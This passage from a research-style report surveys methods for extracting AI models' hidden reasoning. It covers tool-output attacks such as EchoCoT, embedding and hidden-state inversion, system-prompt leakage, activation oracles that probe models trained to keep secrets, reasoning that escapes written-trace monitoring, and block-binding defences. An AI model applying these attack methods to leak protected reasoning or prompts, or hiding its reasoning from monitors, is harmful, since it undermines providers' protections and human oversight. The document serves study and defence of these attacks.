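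No extraction succeeded at the first tool call. When the researchers removed the original reasoning from the model's input after that call, the success rate fell to zero for all three models. This is good evidence that the models were copying that reasoning rather than working out the solution again.

These results are also a closer test of whether a language model can copy a long trace accurately than the comparison by Luo and colleagues. But each model in EchoCoT copied its own reasoning, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna copied another model's.

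A match in length was the main check on the replayed blocks, and the failed extractions help show how far to trust it. Qu and colleagues report how many of these failures had about the right length but reworded contents. Their percentages imply that 470 of DeepSeek's 660 extractions had about the right length, and that 16 of those (3%) were reworded. The share was 8% for GLM and 22% for Qwen. A match in length therefore usually meant an accurate copy, but its reliability depended on the model. The rates for Haiku and Luna could also differ.

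### Results for Gemini and Claude

Qu and colleagues then adapted the attack to five commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models, which the paper's references identify as versions of Google's cheaper Flash line. They used 400 questions. Because the original traces were hidden, they could compare the extracted text only with the reported token count and the provider's summary.

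| Target model | Length within 10% | Length off by 10–30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 32.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% |

The figures for Claude are worse than the near-perfect length matches that Javaheri and colleagues got by replaying Sonnet 4.6's blocks to Haiku. Part of the difference may come from how the two teams counted tokens. Qu and colleagues did not have Claude's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so they used a public one. If the public tokenizer produces 15% fewer tokens for the same text, a perfect copy would appear 15% too short. This could explain why so many Claude extractions fall in the second column, but Qu and colleagues did not measure the effect.

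The comparison with the summaries is more favourable. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, split each summary into separate claims and judged whether the extracted text supported them. It found that the text supported an average of 99% of the claims for both Claude models and between 85% and 95% for the Gemini models. These averages exclude extractions whose length was off by more than 30%. A model that solved the problem again in the same way would also produce text that supported most of the claims, so agreement with the summary is much weaker evidence of copying than the word-for-word comparison on the open models.

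Some of the extracted text is hard to explain as a solution written for a reader. While working on a chemistry question, Gemini 3.5 simulated a Google search for the exact wording, then switched to Chinese while trying to recall a university textbook. The longest extraction, from Gemini 2.5, had 33,463 tokens, compared with a reported 32,948 for the original.

EchoCoT also made OpenAI's o4-mini reveal text that matches a publicly reported system prompt for that model. Green had concluded that the models he examined have no system prompt, but o4-mini was not among them, so both findings may be right.

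EchoCoT gives an attacker fewer possible targets than replaying blocks does. It cannot recover reasoning from a stranger's published log, because the source model has to receive the attacker's tool along with the question. The tool may also change the reasoning. On the open models, answers given during the attack matched answers to the plain question in 84% to 93% of cases.

The researchers also tested defences on the open models, where the attack's average success rate was 46% without them. Hiding the number of reasoning tokens reduced the rate to 15%, but it rose to 30% when the attacker estimated the number from total usage and developed new tool responses. An instruction from the application's developer to distrust tool output reduced the rate to 5%, or 10% after the attacker adapted. The adapted attack still extracted 29% of DeepSeek's traces.

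OpenAI acknowledged in its September post that it needed further checks against attacks through tool output, according to Tom's Hardware. In November it reported that automated attackers recovered reasoning from the current request 0.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, far less often than with GPT-6 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable. EchoCoT targets the reasoning a model keeps while it waits for a tool, which is close to the category OpenAI measured. But the 0.9% is an average across six attacking models, as IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports, and does not measure attacks through tools separately.

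### Getting a model to write new reasoning

Other methods produce readable reasoning that may never have been in the hidden trace. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) introduced reasoning exposure prompting, in which the attacker shows the target model worked examples with visible reasoning, written by another model. The target then includes similar reasoning in its own answer.

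Qu and colleagues compared this method with EchoCoT on the three open models. By their 90% criterion, this method succeeded on 0.3% to 1.9% of the OpenThoughts questions and at most 5% of the questions in any other set. On average, only 17% to 20% of the original tokens appeared in matching passages. Asking directly for the reasoning never succeeded, and neither did reconstructing it from the answer and summary, which is the idea behind trace inversion.

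Qu and colleagues chose a criterion that suits their own attack, and text can be useful to a rival without matching the hidden trace. Still, the low scores show that a fluent account of a solution is poor evidence of what the trace contains.

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo and colleagues) goes further by having models reason from scratch in the visible text. The result resembles a model's normal reasoning, so the method is useful for studying how a closed model tends to approach a problem, but it does not recover any particular trace.

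The paper's title describes frontier reasoning as capable yet parsimonious, meaning that it does a lot with few words. Newly written reasoning is only indirect evidence for this, because a model may be briefer in visible text than in its hidden trace. Researchers could check for this difference in a closed model by comparing the length of the new text with the number of tokens billed when the same model reasons normally.

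### How the routes compare

| Route | What the attacker uses | Is a second model needed? | Output | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block replay | Encrypted reasoning block | Yes, to write out the trace | Original text, with possible copying errors | Billed token count and details the decoder could not guess |
| Compaction | Encrypted compaction record | Yes, to write out the record | Original text, possibly condensed | No check mentioned by Infosecurity Magazine |
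| EchoCoT | Text the model sends to a tool | No, though one helped develop the attack | Original text, often nearly word for word on open models | Original traces for open models; length and summaries for commercial ones |
| Reasoning exposure prompting | Visible answer | Only to write the examples | Mostly new text | Original traces of open models |
| *Capable yet Parsimonious* | Visible answer with normal reasoning off | No | New reasoning | Comparison with the normal reasoning of open models |
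| Trace inversion | Visible answer and summary | Yes, to reconstruct the trace | Reconstruction | Performance of student models |

It is still unclear whether a rival needs the original text. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, small student models trained on full traces gained little lasting advantage over those trained on expanded summaries. But according to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI reports that in an internal study of cybersecurity skills, students trained on exact traces generally did better than those trained on summaries, and kept that advantage after reinforcement learning when given more computation at the time of answering. OpenAI used the summaries as customers receive them, so its study does not show whether expanding them would have closed the gap.

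### Protecting everything made from the reasoning

Compaction turned protected reasoning into a new record with weaker protection. To prevent this, a provider can make each record inherit the restrictions on everything that went into it. If a record contains reasoning from several blocks, and Aᵢ is the set of models that may read block i, then the models that may read the record are

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

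The symbol ∩ means that a model must belong to every set. If one of the blocks is restricted to GPT-5.6 Sol, only Sol may read the record, so GPT-4o could not have received it. But a customer who compacts a conversation can no longer switch to another model. A provider could instead leave the reasoning out of the record, which would let other models read the record but lose some of the benefit of compaction.

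OpenAI has since prevented older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to IT之家. To stop an attack like Xint's, the restriction has to cover compaction records as well as reasoning blocks.

The rule is harder to apply to readable text. A model's answer, summary and tool messages all depend on its reasoning, and the customer needs to read some of them. EchoCoT's attackers even used the token count on the bill. Binding a block to its model would not stop that model from copying its own trace into a tool call, so protection again depends on refusals and output filters.

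Removing the reasoning blocks from an agent log before publishing it may not remove all the reasoning. The compaction records may still contain some of it in encrypted form, and the tool calls may contain more in plain text. Publishers should therefore remove the compaction records too, and search the tool calls for secrets as carefully as the rest of the log.

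## Can one model read another's internal numbers rather than its text?

A reasoning block decrypts to text, so a decoder model only has to copy it. But models compute with internal numbers, and some systems store those numbers or send them to other companies. A decoder that receives them has to translate them into words.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network updates these vectors, and the model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The vectors are called the network's activations, or hidden state. An embedding model instead condenses a whole text into one vector, an embedding, so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings.

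The API customers in the earlier attacks never receive a reasoning model's activations. Those who might read such numbers are mostly database hosts, companies that run a model for someone else, and researchers who study a model's internals. Some want to recover the text that produced the numbers, which is called inversion. Others want a description of what the model was representing, whether or not it appeared as text.

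### Recovering a text from its embedding

Companies that search their documents by meaning often store the embeddings with an outside service and keep the text private. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50–70% of a text's words from its embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole texts word for word.

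Their attacker has one embedding, e, and can send new texts to the embedding model, φ, but cannot see inside it. The aim is to find the text whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. There are far too many possible texts to try, so the method, Vec2Text, starts from a guess and improves it:

1. A decoder with about 235 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, guesses the text from e.
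2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding back.
3. A second decoder receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main tests.

For Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the method's first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share of exact matches to 41%, and following several candidate corrections at once raised it to 92%. With an OpenAI embedding model, the share of exact matches fell from 61% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts that averaged 81 tokens. The method could still expose private details when it missed the exact wording. It recovered 26% of embedded clinical notes exactly, but 89% of the full names in them.

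*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated some of these tests with mixed results. On short questions from the website Quora, the reproduction scored 95.1 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlapping word sequences, against 95.5 in the original. On another set of short texts, it scored 57.7 against 80.7. The method's performance also depended on text length, and it was less reliable on text unlike its training data.

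An attacker who inverts an embedding can check the result by embedding the recovered text. If the new vector is identical to the original one, the text is almost certainly correct, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. An attacker who decodes a reasoning block cannot check it this way, because they cannot encrypt the transcript with the provider's key and compare.

### Recovering a prompt from output probabilities

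Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Model Inversion* that a model's next-token probabilities also reveal much of the prompt. They replaced one early word in a passage with a synonym and found that the probabilities at the end still differed slightly. Most of the remaining information was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which have almost no effect on what the model writes.

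The inverted model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, gives 32,000 probabilities at each step. This list was cut into 42 pieces, each piece was converted into a vector that a text model can process, and a decoder of 222 million parameters was trained to write out the prompt. The decoder exactly recovered 27% of held-out prompts, and between 6% and 11% of prompts in two human-written collections from narrower fields.

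The decoder was about 30 times smaller than the model it inverted. Asking for the prompt worked better than inversion on the ordinary version of Llama-2, where the best of 20 hand-written requests recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly. The chat version was instructed to keep its prompt secret, and none of those requests recovered a single prompt exactly. Inversion still recovered 23%, because the prompt affects the model's output probabilities even when the model refuses to reveal it.

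Many APIs return only the text or a few probabilities. Morris and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the missing probabilities by making a very large number of requests. A decoder given only the model's text output got many of the words in the prompts right but recovered no prompt exactly.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) recovers hidden prompts using the probabilities from several steps instead of one. Each step gives tens of thousands of probabilities, but they vary in far fewer independent ways, so a linear calculation can compress them without losing information. Using more steps made exact recovery 2 to 3.5 times as frequent as with earlier methods, and in one case raised the rate from 17% to 60%.

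Some newer methods use only the response text. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate text backwards, starting with the response and ending with the prompt. It counts any prompt that would lead to a sufficiently similar response as a success. That is reasonable for reproducing a model's behaviour, but the prompt it finds may not be the one the user wrote.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

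Hidden states allow much more accurate recovery than probabilities. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model almost never maps two different texts to the same final vector. For two texts s and s′, they consider the squared distance between the final vectors as a function of the model's parameters θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

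This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen parameters have no chance of landing in. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the parameters for which the distance is not zero. They then show that ordinary training steps do not move the parameters into the set where the distance is zero.

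*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) objects that language models are not invertible in the strict sense, because several of their components map different inputs to the same output. The two papers are compatible, because these components can merge arbitrary vectors but the theorem concerns only vectors that come from real sequences of tokens. The theorem does not rule out vectors too close for a computer to tell apart, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any model they tested.

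Their recovery method, SIPIT, relies on the fact that the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker needs the model's weights and the vectors for every position at one layer:

1. For the first position, the attacker runs candidate tokens through the model and compares the resulting vectors with the observed one.
2. Only the correct token gives a match, so the attacker keeps it.
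3. With that token in place, the attacker tests candidates for the next position, and so on to the end.

Recovering a text of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, and a guided search needs far fewer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the method tried 0.21% of them on average, or about 270 per position.

SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2. It also recovered every token of 50 prompts of 10 tokens from compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It uses the model itself for checking, so there is no separate decoder to train. But the prompts were short, and each Llama prompt took about nine minutes. At the same speed per token, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would take more than six days on the single graphics processor the researchers used.

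The final vector alone also identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

Hidden states become available to outsiders when a customer pays another company to run an open-weight model but does not want that company to see the prompts. Cryptographic methods can keep the prompts secret, but they are slow, especially for certain steps of the calculation. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster compromise, in which the company running the model receives the hidden states shuffled. The scheme's security depends on the enormous number of possible orders.

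Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, recovered prompts from hidden states with nearly perfect accuracy across several open-weight models. Like SIPIT, their attack works through the text in order. It uses a language model to rank candidate tokens. The paper reports that the attack remained effective despite shuffling and added noise. Noise had looked more promising as a defense for embeddings. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount sharply reduced Vec2Text's accuracy but barely affected search.

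*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) attacks disguised key-value caches, which hold intermediate numbers for earlier tokens so that a model doesn't have to recompute them. Across 602 prompts containing about 360,000 tokens, the attack recovered every token but not their order. A language model then restored much of the meaning by rearranging the tokens. Changing the disguise's secret settings cut recovery to 0.4%, but only until the attacker recalibrated the attack.

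Companies can also split a model's layers across several machines, so that each machine receives only intermediate vectors. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) and *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) study attacks on this setup. Splitting the model at a deeper layer may offer little protection, since SIPIT took only slightly longer at the last layer than at the first.

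These results mainly concern open-weight models. An outsider who obtained hidden states from Claude or GPT could not run SIPIT, because testing candidates requires the model's weights.

### Translating numbers from an unknown model

A weaker model that can copy a stronger model's reasoning as text cannot simply process the stronger model's activations, because vectors are much less portable than text. Two models may use vectors of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same position in a vector can mean something different in each model.

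Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, show that a network can sometimes learn the translation. Their attacker has a database of embeddings from an unknown model, which they cannot query, and a different embedding model of their own. They know only roughly what kind of text the database contains. If A₁ converts the unknown vectors into a shared form, T processes that form and B₂ converts it into the known model's format, the translation of a vector u is

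F(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

The researchers trained these parts on embeddings from the two models, using different texts for each, so there were no matching pairs. The training goals were that translated vectors would be hard to distinguish from the known model's own, would return to their starting point when translated back, and would keep their distances from one another. The method works only if both models arrange meanings in a similar way, which the researchers argue is generally true.

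Translation worked well with a million embeddings from the unknown model and nearly as well with 50,000. With 10,000, the translated vector was closest to the correct one only about 1% of the time.

With the best pair of models, an existing inversion method extracted some information from 80% of 50 corporate emails after translation. GPT-4o judged whether each output revealed anything about the original. The outputs were far from transcripts. For an email about an expense report awaiting approval, the recovered text mentioned an upcoming expense statement and a garbled date. Such a leak could still harm the email's author, but it would be of little use to someone who needed the exact text.

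The highest recovery rates depended on very different kinds of access:

| Numbers the attacker has | Access to the source model | Decoder | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text embedding | Can submit new texts | Two networks of about 235 million parameters | 92% of 32-token texts recovered exactly |
| Probabilities for one next token | Example prompts with their probabilities | 222 million parameters | 27% of prompts recovered exactly |
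| Hidden states for every position | Full weights | None beyond the model itself | 100% of tokens in prompts of 10–20 tokens |
| Many embeddings from an unknown model | None | Trained translator and an existing inversion method | Some information from up to 80% of emails |

### Describing an activation in words

An activation can represent something that appears nowhere in the text. For example, a model playing a guessing game must keep track of the secret word while giving hints that avoid it, and recovering the prompt would not reveal that word.

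Interpretability researchers have built decoders that read a model's internal activations. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) inserts an activation into an ordinary language model and has it continue the text from there. LatentQA (Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains the decoder to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this training to more varied tasks. They distinguish the target model, whose activations they want to understand, from the oracle, which answers questions about them.

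The activation enters the oracle in four steps:

1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record its activation vectors at a chosen layer.
2. They give the oracle the layer number, one placeholder token for each vector, and a question in ordinary language.
3. The oracle processes this input normally through its second layer. At each placeholder, the researchers then add the matching vector to the oracle's own activation.
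4. The oracle's remaining layers process the combined vectors, and it writes an answer.

The addition in the third step follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the vector from the target model and the double bars denote length. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the activation already there. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the oracle receives v shrunk to length 10. Without this adjustment, activations from different layers could have very different effects only because of their size.

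An unmodified model often cannot interpret the inserted vector, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the target model had received, such as which tone it should adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle received activations for up to 20 tokens and had to predict the tokens just before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so researchers can generate examples from any collection of text.

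Training adjusted a small set of added parameters and took 10 hours of processor time for an oracle with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In the guessing game, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For secret instructions hidden in a coded prompt, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The best text-only method has the model complete a partly written user message. The oracles matched or beat that method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks but did worse on the third.

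### Can a smaller or different model be the decoder?

A much smaller decoder can work for inversion, as the 222-million-parameter decoder for Llama-2 did. There is little evidence, however, that a weaker model can describe a stronger model's activations. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, each oracle started as a copy of the target model or of the model from which the target was fine-tuned, so the oracle and target had the same size and closely related internal formats.

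Karvonen et al. cite two studies in which decoders interpreted activations from a different model (Costarelli et al., 2024; Li et al., 2025). Li et al. also found that models explained their own computations better than they explained another model's. Karvonen et al. did not measure or report how much accuracy drops when the decoder is a different model.

A smaller oracle would have to learn the target's internal format, and it might also lack the knowledge to put some of the target's concepts into words. Copying a reasoning trace poses neither problem, which is why Claude Haiku 4.5 could transcribe solutions it could not reliably have found on its own.

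### Telling a reading from a guess

Anyone with the original text can measure the accuracy of an inverted text, but a description of an activation has no original to compare it with. If an oracle answers that the model is thinking about fraud, a researcher may have no independent record of what the model was representing. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly and would answer even when their confidence was low.

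The oracle may also answer correctly by recovering the surrounding text from the activation and then responding as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this the text-inversion problem, but an attacker who wanted the text would consider it a success.

One way around this is to plant facts in the model that the text does not contain. In the PersonaQA test, researchers train a model on the tastes and nationalities of 100 fictional people. They give it only a person's name and ask the decoder for, say, that person's favourite food. Li and colleagues, who devised the test, found that earlier LatentQA decoders did hardly better than chance. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, oracles for open-weight models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for decoders without the special training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

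These scores show that the oracles read something beyond the text, but most of their answers were still wrong. Some of the errors may have occurred because the facts weren't clearly represented in the open-weight models' activations. Those models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly when asked directly, but fell to near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no choices.

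Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce guessing and dependence on the text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions improved the oracle more than any other single change. All their changes together, including the use of activations from five layers instead of one, raised the score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

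They also compared the oracle with a model that could read only the text. When Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, they asked the original oracle why. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last activation, and 2.10 when it had activations for the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same question from the full text. This is the right kind of comparison because it measures what the activations add to the text. The oracle's answers were still limited, though, since 2.10 out of 5 is a low score.

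Another test is to ask the oracle the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. In the guessing game, Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. That leaves about 18 correct answers per 100 cases, so the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. The researchers could measure this because they knew the secret word. When the answer is unknown, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an oracle might make the same mistake ten times.

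Poor scores can also mislead. A March 2026 critique by Jakkli and colleagues reported that oracles did little better than chance at tasks such as detecting flattery. Bauer and colleagues attribute much of this to a tendency to answer "No". On one such task, the original oracle answered correctly only half the time, but it had picked up a signal that its answers did not show, since it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a true case than for a false one in 83% of pairs.

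Bauer and colleagues conclude that their oracles still invent details frequently. They are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. These compress an activation into a description in words, then try to rebuild the activation from that description. Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original provides a numerical check that an ordinary oracle lacks. A close match would show that the description carries information about the activation, though not that every statement in it is true.

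### Reasoning that never becomes text

Reading a model's written trace is often simpler than reading its activations, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the trace gives the same insight in many settings. The trace would give less insight if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, or opaque recurrence, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In an ordinary model, each token passes through the stack of layers once. With recurrent depth, a model generally repeats some layers several times before it writes the next token:

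sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the hidden state after k repetitions and F is the repeated group of layers. The model outputs a token only after the last repetition, so the intermediate states never become text. If the model used eight repetitions per token, for example, a 1,000-token trace would involve 8,000 passes through those layers, but a decoder model would have only 1,000 tokens to copy.

TechCrunch describes Astra's use of the technique as limited. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company has worked to preserve monitoring of written reasoning since its first reasoning models and calls this a "core goal" of its research. In the quoted response, he neither confirms nor denies that Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI has tested how often attackers can extract Astra's reasoning trace, so the model still writes one.

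The safety researchers quoted in the article are more worried about where the technique could lead. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could greatly increase recurrence. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that models might eventually reason almost entirely in their hidden states.

A replay attack on such a model could produce a perfect transcript and still miss most of the reasoning. Checking the transcript against the billed token count would not reveal the missing reasoning if the count covers only written tokens. Inversion would not help much either, because it recovers the text that led to a hidden state, which the attacker would already have. Only a decoder that describes activations could show what the model worked out between written tokens.

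Bauer and colleagues expect activation oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason without writing it out as text. Their experiments used models that reason in text, so they could build questions from the written trace. With reasoning that never becomes text, researchers would have no such trace to train the oracle on or check its answers against. Only the provider could try to read the activations, unless the model had open weights or its activations left the provider's servers.

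## How does binding a block to its user and session work, and what does it close?

A provider that sends reasoning blocks to customers can still control where they work. It can record in each block who owns it and where in a conversation it belongs, and have the server reject the block if either doesn't match. Green recommended this in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, before anyone had shown that replays could recover a whole trace. Panfilov and colleagues turned the advice into a design in the appendix to their paper but did not build or test it, so readers can judge it only by reasoning through the design.

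### Binding a block to its user

The owner's identity goes into the associated data, the part of a block that the authentication tag protects but the encryption does not hide. The check has four steps:

1. After the source model has reasoned, the server takes the account identifier from the request it has just authenticated and includes it in the new block's associated data.
2. The customer returns the block with a later request.
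3. The server checks the tag. A valid tag shows that nobody has changed the identifier since the server wrote it.
4. The server compares the identifier with the account that sent the request and rejects the block if they differ.

The check suits a stateless API because the server doesn't have to store anything. Panfilov and colleagues call it the simplest and cheapest fix. Strangers could still download a published log, but they couldn't get its blocks decoded through their own accounts. They would also need the owner's key to the provider's API, and some published logs contain readable API keys.

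The same check stops instructions hidden in a stranger's block. If an attacker plants a block in a published session and someone else resumes that session, the server rejects the block because it carries the attacker's identifier. The server would also reject the publisher's legitimate blocks, so anyone resuming a shared session would have to do so without the earlier reasoning.

The "user" in this scheme is whoever holds the API account. Hundreds of people may use a chat application through its developer's single account, and the server would treat them all as one user. Green warned developers that an attacker might insert reasoning blocks into such an application's conversation. User binding would reject a block the attacker had produced from another account, but not one from the application's own account.

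### A user check that broke an honest product

At least one route to OpenAI's models seems to have had such a check in February 2026. *Incident Report*, by Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describes how it disrupted LiteLLM, their company's software for routing requests to AI models. LiteLLM can spread a customer's requests over several deployments, which may belong to different regions or organisations. When LiteLLM sent a block to a deployment under a different organisation, OpenAI's API replied that the organisation's identifier did not match.

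If a router picks one of N deployments at random, a follow-up request reaches the wrong one with probability

1 − 1/N

With four deployments, that is 75%. LiteLLM now labels each block with the deployment it came from and sends follow-up requests back to that deployment. Other requests can still go to any deployment.

Kankute and colleagues believe that OpenAI encrypts each block with the organisation's own key. An identifier stored in the block would better explain the error message, because a wrong key would normally produce only a mismatched tag. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex App* makes a similar point.

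Later results are hard to reconcile with this check. Green replayed OpenAI's blocks between accounts in May, and in July Panfilov and colleagues decoded more than 237,000 GPT blocks from published logs. Green's accounts could have belonged to one organisation, but that can't explain how Panfilov and colleagues decoded strangers' blocks. OpenAI may have removed the check before these results, or applied it only to some routes or blocks.

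### Binding a block to its session and predecessor

User binding still lets customers move their own blocks between conversations. To prevent this, Panfilov and colleagues propose a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value, and nobody can practically find a different input with the same value. Each block in the chain carries a hash that depends on the block before it:

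τₙ₊₁ = H (user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H (τₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that one item follows another. The identifiers name the account and the conversation, and the salts are extra values that make the hash harder to guess. The server puts the result in the associated data of block n + 1.

The equation uses τ for two different things. Panfilov and colleagues define τₙ as the reasoning content of block n, but the τₙ₊₁ on the left is a hash. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build the scheme. If each hash covered only the previous hash, the chain would not depend on the reasoning at all. If it covered only the previous reasoning, removing a block would affect only the next link, whereas Panfilov and colleagues write that every later hash would need recomputing. A version that agrees with both their definition and that remark is

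hₙ₊₁ = H (user_id ‖ session_id ‖ H (Pₙ ‖ hₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

where Pₙ is the reasoning in block n and hₙ is the hash that block n carries.

To check block 5, the server decrypts block 4, computes h₅ from the reasoning and hash inside, and compares it with the value in block 5. The check fails if the customer has removed or replaced block 4. The server checks block 4 against block 3 in the same way, and so on back to the start. Customers therefore can't rearrange genuine blocks into a conversation that never took place.

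Panfilov and colleagues don't say where the salts are kept, but at least one has to stay secret. The associated data is readable, so if every salt were known, someone with a short block could guess its reasoning, compute the hash and check it against the value in the next block. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses a similar chain and puts the random value inside the encrypted part of the block, where the server can recover it but the customer can't read it.

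Song's chain is also more complete. Each link covers the model, the session, the turn number, the previous link, the request, the visible response and the hidden history. Song designed it for a different purpose, to let customers verify that a provider ran the model it advertised. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it defines the chain without testing it as a defence against replay. Still, the chain includes the request and visible response, which the equation by Panfilov and colleagues omits. They describe binding user turns as well as reasoning, but τₙ contains only reasoning, so a customer could keep the blocks in order and rewrite the visible messages between them.

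Panfilov and colleagues suggest a stricter check that also covers the prompt and the whole preceding conversation. Anthropic now runs such a check for some models, covering the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block.

### What a session means to a server without memory

A stateless server has no list of open sessions, and Panfilov and colleagues do not explain how it would know which session a request belongs to. The server could create a session identifier for the first request, put it in the first block and copy it into each later block. It would then assign each later request to the session identified in that request's blocks.

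This lets the server detect a request that mixes blocks from two sessions, but not a block that arrives alone, because there is no other identifier to conflict with. A lone block from turn 5 still fails because block 4 is missing, but a lone block from turn 1 has no predecessor, so the request looks like the ordinary start of a second turn. Hashing the visible messages too would force the attacker to supply the original question, but anyone who asked it or downloaded the log has it.

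### How a Merkle tree lets old turns go

Long conversations need compaction, which removes old blocks. In a simple chain, the oldest surviving block would then refer to a predecessor that no longer exists. Panfilov and colleagues propose a Merkle tree, which summarises many items in one hash but still allows each item to be checked separately.

Suppose a session has eight blocks. The server first hashes each block, which gives L₁ to L₈. It then hashes neighbouring values in pairs:

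N₁₂ = H (L₁ ‖ L₂), and likewise N₃₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈

N₁₄ = H (N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄) and N₅₈ = H (N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈)

R = H (N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈)

R is the root, and a change to any block would change it. To check that block 5 belongs to the session, the server needs the block and three hashes: L₆, N₇₈ and N₁₄. It computes L₅ from the block, combines it with L₆ to get N₅₆, combines that with N₇₈ to get N₅₈, and combines that with N₁₄ to get R. If the result equals the known root, block 5 is genuine and in its proper place. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the length of the session. Checking a block in a session of 1,000 blocks takes ten, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each.

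If compaction removes blocks 1 to 4, the single hash N₁₄ can stand for all four, so the server can still check blocks 5 to 8 against the same root. The left or right position of each hash also fixes the order of the blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues have the provider keep the root, or a few hashes from lower in the tree. This is very little data, but storing it means the API is no longer entirely stateless. The provider could instead send the root to the customer in authenticated form. But an older root would still pass authentication, so the server couldn't tell whether the customer had gone back to an earlier point. In Song's scheme, the client has to keep the latest link to detect this.

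Anthropic's system avoids the problem more simply. After the API itself compacts a conversation, the check starts at the newest compaction record, so older turns no longer affect the result.

### The four properties, and why one cannot hold as written

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a practical scheme could have:

- Order (P1): if block Y depends on block X, the server can verify that X came first.
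- Full integrity (P2): exactly the right predecessor comes before each block, with nothing left out.
- Leak monitoring (P3): the provider compares published or reported text with decoded reasoning that reaches it through support and abuse reports, and flags the accounts responsible.
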